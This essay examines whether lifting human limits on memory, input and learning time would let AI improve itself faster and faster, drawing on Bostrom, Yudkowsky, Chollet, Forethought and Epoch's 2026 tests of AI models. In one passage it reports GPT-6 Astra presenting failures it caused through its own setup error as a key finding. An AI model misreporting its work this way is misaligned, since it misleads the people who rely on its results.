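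The elephant is a harder test for the rule. It takes more than ten years to grow up, so if computation depends on cortical neurons, its product should be roughly a third of a person's. That difference seems small when people have science and elephants don't. Supporters of the rule can reply that people crossed a threshold at which knowledge began to accumulate, as in the calculation about culture. But then much of the difference comes from culture, and the product explains only how people reached the threshold. If all neurons counted equally, the elephant's product would be larger than a person's. Supporters count mainly cortical neurons because most neurons in the cerebellum have very few synapses. This is reasonable, but it makes the rule more flexible.

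Ravens fit the rule less well. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that hand-raised ravens performed much like adult apes at four months old on most of a broad set of tests. The apes had larger brains and had been learning for many times as long, so the rule predicts a large gap. Perhaps the tests missed what apes learn over the years, or perhaps ravens inherit more of what they need. Either way, the apes' extra learning time raised their scores much less than the rule implies.

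People spend longer growing up than almost any other animal. Caring for a child for years is a burden on adults, so a long childhood must bring some benefit, most likely time to learn the language, skills and knowledge that earlier generations have built up. But extra time helps only if the learner can use it. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that apes with more than four years of language training still average about 1.6 words per utterance, while children reach three or four words by the age of three.

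## Would removing these limits make intelligence grow faster?

Apes gain little from extra years of language training. A person with perfect recall or faster input might also improve for a while and then stop. One large gain is therefore not enough to support forecasts that AI will improve faster and faster, because they require each gain to make the next one come sooner.

### One gain or many

Perfect recall would bring a student a one-time gain, because nobody can remove the same limit twice.

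In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the condition for continued growth as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Growth speeds up only if the skilled effort that goes into improving a system (optimization power) increases faster than the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance).

Suppose AI programs do all the research on AI software, and their first big improvement takes ten months. It makes them twice as productive, but the next improvement takes 1.6 times as much work because they have used up the easiest ideas. The second step then takes

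10 × 1.6 / 2 = 8 months.

If the pattern continues, the third step takes 6.4 months and the fourth about 5.1. The total never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 months, however many steps there are. The pattern can't continue forever, since it would allow a million improvements in just over four years, but it shows what forecasters mean by acceleration.

The result depends heavily on the factor of 1.6 by which the work grows with each improvement. If the work doubles each time, every step lasts ten months. If it grows by a factor of 2.5, the steps last 10, 12.5 and 15.6 months, so progress slows down even though the researchers become twice as productive with each step.

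### Forecasts about digital minds

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists ways in which a mind running on a computer could outdo a biological one. Its owners could give it more memory and processing power, and it could rewrite its own algorithms. It could also copy itself, and the copies could pass on skills directly, whereas people have to teach each other.

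Bostrom compares the speeds of components in brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles per second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, and light in a computer's optical links travels more than a million times as fast. These figures don't give the speed of a whole mind. A mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a person would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours.

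Bostrom, a leading forecaster of superintelligence, doesn't base his forecast on feeding data into human brains faster. He argues that extra input would hardly speed up thinking or learning unless the rest of the brain improved too. The eyes already send the brain about ten million bits per second, and the brain has a large visual cortex for interpreting them.

More memory, more speed and more copies are all one-time gains, however large. Rewriting the algorithms can lead to further gains, because a better algorithm can help find the next one. The other advantages contribute to growth only if they speed up the search for better algorithms. Sotala and Bostrom describe what is possible but don't measure how much each advantage would add. There is now some evidence on memory, since a large lookup table reduced the data a language model needed by only 8 percent.

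### What a few frames of video can reveal

Some forecasts rely on the idea that strong enough reasoning needs hardly any data. The best-known illustration is the short story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, with each change delivering one bit. The stars stop after a month and a half, when 4.2 million bits have arrived. People notice that the pattern nearly repeats every 16,384 bits and work out that it is a picture. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and it fits a theory some of them had already formed, in which objects move in five-dimensional space.

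Over the following decades they work out much of the physics of the aliens' universe. Eventually they hack the aliens' computers and escape into the aliens' world. All of this takes three days in the aliens' time. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

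Yudkowsky accepts that one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty bits can therefore single out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses. At ten bits per second, a person takes in 4.2 million bits in about a week of waking life, which can single out one of 2^4,200,000 such hypotheses.

If Yudkowsky is right, narrow input doesn't hold people back. The characters in his story receive one bit per second, a tenth of what a person uses, and succeed because a whole civilization spends ten years thinking about each picture. The story supports the forecast that better reasoning would be powerful, but it counts against the idea that people would become much more intelligent if they could take in more information.

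The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that frames of the apple wouldn't be enough to derive even Newton's theory of gravity, in which all masses attract each other. Two frames might show that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions, and a third might show that it accelerates. After that, new frames quickly become less useful, and the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

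The missing evidence is also far too faint for a webcam to record. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. On video, the two apples fall side by side and don't visibly move closer, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. The simplest explanation would be that the ground pulls things down, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

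titotal illustrates the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced either from the pictures.

The disagreement is partly about what it means to have a hypothesis. Yudkowsky claimed that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps as less likely than Newton's theory. A mind that had explored enough mathematics might well list relativity among many possibilities. But to use it, the mind would have to know which possibility was true, and that would require observations from purpose-built instruments. titotal agrees that an AI given the same experimental results could reason much faster than people did.

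### Conclusions that take many steps

Even when the data contain the answer, finding it can take a lot of work. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous former researcher at Amazon and Google Brain, gives the example of a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The map contains everything he needs, but ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and twenty allow about 6 × 10^16. A computer that checked a billion trips per second would take nearly two years to check every trip through twenty cities.

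The essay argues that learning works the same way. A child can't learn to raise numbers to powers before learning to multiply. On this view, intelligence consists largely of stored ideas that a learner can reuse, so a mind that knew nothing couldn't be superintelligent. It would first have to build up ideas one after another, which would take a lot of data and processing. The essay rules out a sudden jump from knowing nothing to superintelligence, but not superintelligence itself.

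Mathematicians have found routes through tens of thousands of points and proved them the shortest, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once, so the travelling salesman problem is a less helpful example than it seems. A better method can reduce the number of steps a task takes, and nobody knows the minimum for a task such as discovering gravity. Even a minimum number of steps wouldn't imply a minimum number of years, because a faster computer would finish them sooner.

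One reader raised AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and the board game Go to a superhuman level from the rules alone, rediscovering centuries of human theory in a short time. The essay's reply was that playing millions of games counts as a lot of processing. That is true, but the processing took very little time by human standards, and time is what matters most to a forecaster. AlphaZero could produce all its own data because the rules determine the result of every move, whereas an AI studying gravity or medicine has no such rules to practise with.

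### Chollet on surroundings and culture

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, raised a broader objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence develops through a brain's interaction with its body, surroundings and culture, and that most of what people can do comes from tools, books and institutions. He thought an AI with a superhuman brain, raised in a human body in the modern world, would probably end up no more capable than a smart person today. If so, improving the brain alone would soon stop increasing intelligence.

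But apes raised by people still fall far behind children, so the brain sets a limit too. Language models start with much of the written record of human culture, so Chollet's limit matters less for them at first and more when they have to go beyond what people have written.

Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and methods. The number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, yet he judged that progress has been roughly steady. If the workforce doubles every 20 years and the pace stays the same, each discovery takes twice as much work as a similar one 20 years before. This corresponds to the example where every step lasts ten months.

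This is a good reason to expect discoveries to get harder, although there is no agreed scale for measuring scientific progress. It doesn't settle what will happen with AI, which could increase the number of researchers much faster than human population growth ever allowed.

### AI's record in 2026

Leading AI models are already free of much of these limits. They have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, they can take in several books at once, and companies run many copies of them. If poor recall and narrow input are what hold people back, these models should be far better than people at almost all computer work.

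In some kinds of mathematics they are. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

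OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. The model also scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, from a series of tests that Chollet started. These results are evidence of reasoning because a model couldn't simply recall the answer to an old conjecture or an unfamiliar game.

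The research group Epoch AI got very different results when it tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Hong found that the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

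The mistakes are clearer in an earlier round, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) recounts how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Another model designed a chart so crowded that readers would miss the point, although it had seen many examples of Epoch's simple style. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

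The test is strict, and the result of "none" partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A model that meets most of the requirements may still save an employee some time, although someone has to find and fix its mistakes. But these were ordinary tasks for capable people with far worse memories than the models.

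Other observers describe the same unevenness. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition but is well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Models also differ from one another in their strengths. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

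Vast recall alone predicts neither the success in mathematics nor the failures at Epoch. In 2023, GPT-4 had already been trained on far more text than any person has read, but it couldn't prove famous conjectures. Today's leading models predict text better, have had much more reinforcement learning and spend longer reasoning. Recall surely helps them, for instance by supplying an obscure theorem, but it isn't what changed most in the three years since.

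A better distinction between the two kinds of task is whether a computer can check the work. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times, and Lean will reject every wrong attempt. A proof also needs no new observations. No program can check whether a research question is worth asking or whether a strange result comes from a faulty setup. These explanations overlap, and nobody has tested them by changing one thing at a time.

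The failures at Epoch matter for the feedback claim because improving AI takes a lot of this kind of judgement. Somebody has to choose promising experiments, set them up properly and notice when a result is an artefact. If models can't yet do that reliably, people still limit the pace of the research, however fast the models write code.

### Three kinds of data shortage

In September 2026, Forethought examined whether a lack of data would prevent a software intelligence explosion, which is accelerating progress driven by AI systems that improve AI software without needing more hardware. Forethought distinguished three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means a company needs more data like the data it has, such as further programming exercises of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality means it needs better examples of a skill, such as expert solutions in place of average ones.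 A shortage of coverage means it has no data on a skill, such as how to run the machines in a particular factory.

Before any intelligence explosion, AI has to become as good as people at AI research. Forethought thinks a lack of data could delay this considerably. AI can learn from plenty of computer code, but there are few records of how good researchers decide what to try. If models continue to generalize poorly from reinforcement learning, companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Epoch's results suggest this is a real obstacle.

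Forethought dates the start of the intelligence explosion to when a company's AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. Together they might then make perhaps ten times as much progress as the people alone, because their strengths differ. The AI systems would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable, but would probably still need more data than people to learn something new.

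From then on, Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to matter much. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate progress in software, which by definition means reaching the same ability with less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

The argument is weaker if better data produced much of that past progress. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that it did. Patel notes that makers of open models catch up with the leaders within months. They can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but they can't see the tricks used to train it, so he concludes that data matter more than the tricks. Forethought accepts that better data may explain much of the measured gains, which makes the quality of future data important.

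### Learning beyond the human record

AI companies have improved their training data mainly by getting more out of what people already know. They filter out bad text, rewrite good text and pay experts. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best people, this source of better data runs out, a point Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling.

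AI would then have to make better examples than any it has seen. It could think for a long time about a problem and train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. It could also set itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, checking that 97 × 89 is 8,633 takes a moment, but finding those factors takes much longer. Companies already produce some data above the human level this way. In many areas the data have been approaching the ceiling for some time, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

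The other obstacle is what Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer well because they have trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. When AI invents a successor, there will be only a few papers about it, all written by AI. A system that learns slowly from little data might then fall behind people at the new methods, even if it had matched them at the old ones.

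When there is little material on a new method, AI can write its own tutorials and worked examples, much as language models already turn scarce text into varied practice material. This takes time and compute. A company could avoid that work by sticking with familiar methods, but it would miss better ones.

Forethought concludes that these obstacles would delay an explosion but not stop the acceleration, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes. It says the obstacles make every step harder by about the same proportion. In the example, a uniform delay of 50 percent turns steps of 10, 8 and 6.4 months into steps of 15, 12 and 9.6. The total for all steps rises from 50 months to 75, but each step still takes four-fifths as long as the one before.

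The full analysis describes a milder delay. Passing the human ceiling slows progress only once, and the paradigm tax ends when AI can master new methods without a large human record. Under either explanation, progress accelerates again.

### If the delay grows

The conclusion holds only if the delay doesn't keep growing. In the example, each step without any delay takes 0.8 times as long as the last. If the factor by which data problems lengthen a step grows by a quarter each time, the two effects cancel, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The table compares several possibilities, with times in months:

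| Delay | First four steps | Ten steps in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 | 45 |
| First three steps take 50% longer | 15, 12, 9.6, 5.1 | 57 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 15, 12, 9.6, 7.7 | 67 |
| 50% at first, and the factor grows by 10% per step | 15, 13.2, 11.6, 10.2 | 90 |
| 50% at first, and the factor grows by 25% per step | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 150 |
| 50% at first, and the factor grows by 40% per step | 15, 16.8, 18.8, 21.1 | 263 |

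The delay could grow for at least two reasons. Every new method takes AI research further from anything people have written, so the human record might become less useful. And as the work improves, it may become harder to tell whether a new piece is better. A proof checker can verify mathematical work at any level, but an AI choosing research projects might have to run them to find out which are better, and each could take more compute than the last.

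The delay could also shrink. A system that learns new methods from fewer examples needs less practice text for the next one, so going through the delay once might shorten later ones. Forethought gives good reasons to expect this for the paradigm tax, since companies would work directly on the problem. Its case is less convincing for data quality in fields without easy, reliable checks. Nobody has measured how either delay changes from one step to the next, because no AI system has yet gone through several such steps without people.

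### Many copies and a fixed number of chips

Inefficient learning doesn't necessarily make AI expensive. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train that person, because they would be old before they finished and could then do only one job at a time. A model can learn the same material in parallel on a huge number of chips, and its owner can spread the cost over billions of uses. If teaching a model a skill costs 10,000 times as much as teaching a person, but the model then does the work of a million people, the training cost per worker is a hundredth of the cost of teaching a person.

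This works best for common tasks, because someone has to know in advance what to teach. In a job that brings a new kind of problem every week, the owner gets few uses out of each lesson. Patel considers software engineering such a job and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

Patel says the companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers make learning more efficient. A slow learner can produce a faster one, as evolution did with the human brain, but that took hundreds of millions of years. He leaves open whether today's kind of AI can solve the remaining problems.

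Copies and their experiments also need chips, and the supply of chips by definition grows only slowly during a software intelligence explosion. Forethought considers this a more serious threat to acceleration than limits on data. Some software improvements work well only in larger models with more training, so progress in algorithms might be only half as fast if training compute stayed constant.

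Forethought summarizes the feedback in a number called r. In models of this kind, r is how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r)

times as much work as the one before. With an r of about 1.5, that comes to the 1.6 in the example. If a shortage of compute halves r, each doubling takes 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 times as much work. The steps then last 10, 12.8 and 16.4 months, so progress slows down. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block an explosion.

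Waiting time sets another limit. Suppose two months of every step go into a training run that nobody can shorten, and only the other eight months shrink by a fifth each time. The first ten steps take 56 months, not much more than the 45 they would take if all ten months shrank. But later steps approach a minimum of two months, as Amdahl's law implies, so the acceleration fades out.

### Learning from the physical world

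Even if AI research accelerated, AI would still have to learn thousands of jobs that it had never practised. Forethought expects it to learn them quickly, because a good learning algorithm usually works in more than one field. AlphaZero's algorithm can learn both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers designed the transformer for language, but it also works for images and sound. Humans evolved their ability to learn when they lived as hunters, and they now use it to learn physics.

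These examples show that an algorithm can work in a new field, but not that it needs little data there. Transformers can control robots, but they still need far more demonstrations than a person does. Only the human brain is clearly an efficient learner in so many fields. Forethought suggests that companies could develop new algorithms on some digital tasks and test them on very different ones, which would at least show whether their efficiency carries over.

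It also estimates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, companies could collect more than 300 years of experience per occupation. Many firms would refuse, because their staff's knowledge sets them apart from competitors. An AI company could offer them a high price, or train a separate model that only the firm may use. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion.

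But 300 years of experience in four-month pieces differs from one long career, because no recording would follow a bridge from its design to its first repairs, or a pupil from her first lesson to her final exam. Old records can fill some of these gaps. Many copies of an AI can run different experiments at the same time, but they can't make a single experiment finish sooner. Testing whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years will take ten years, even with a thousand trials at once, unless someone finds an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.
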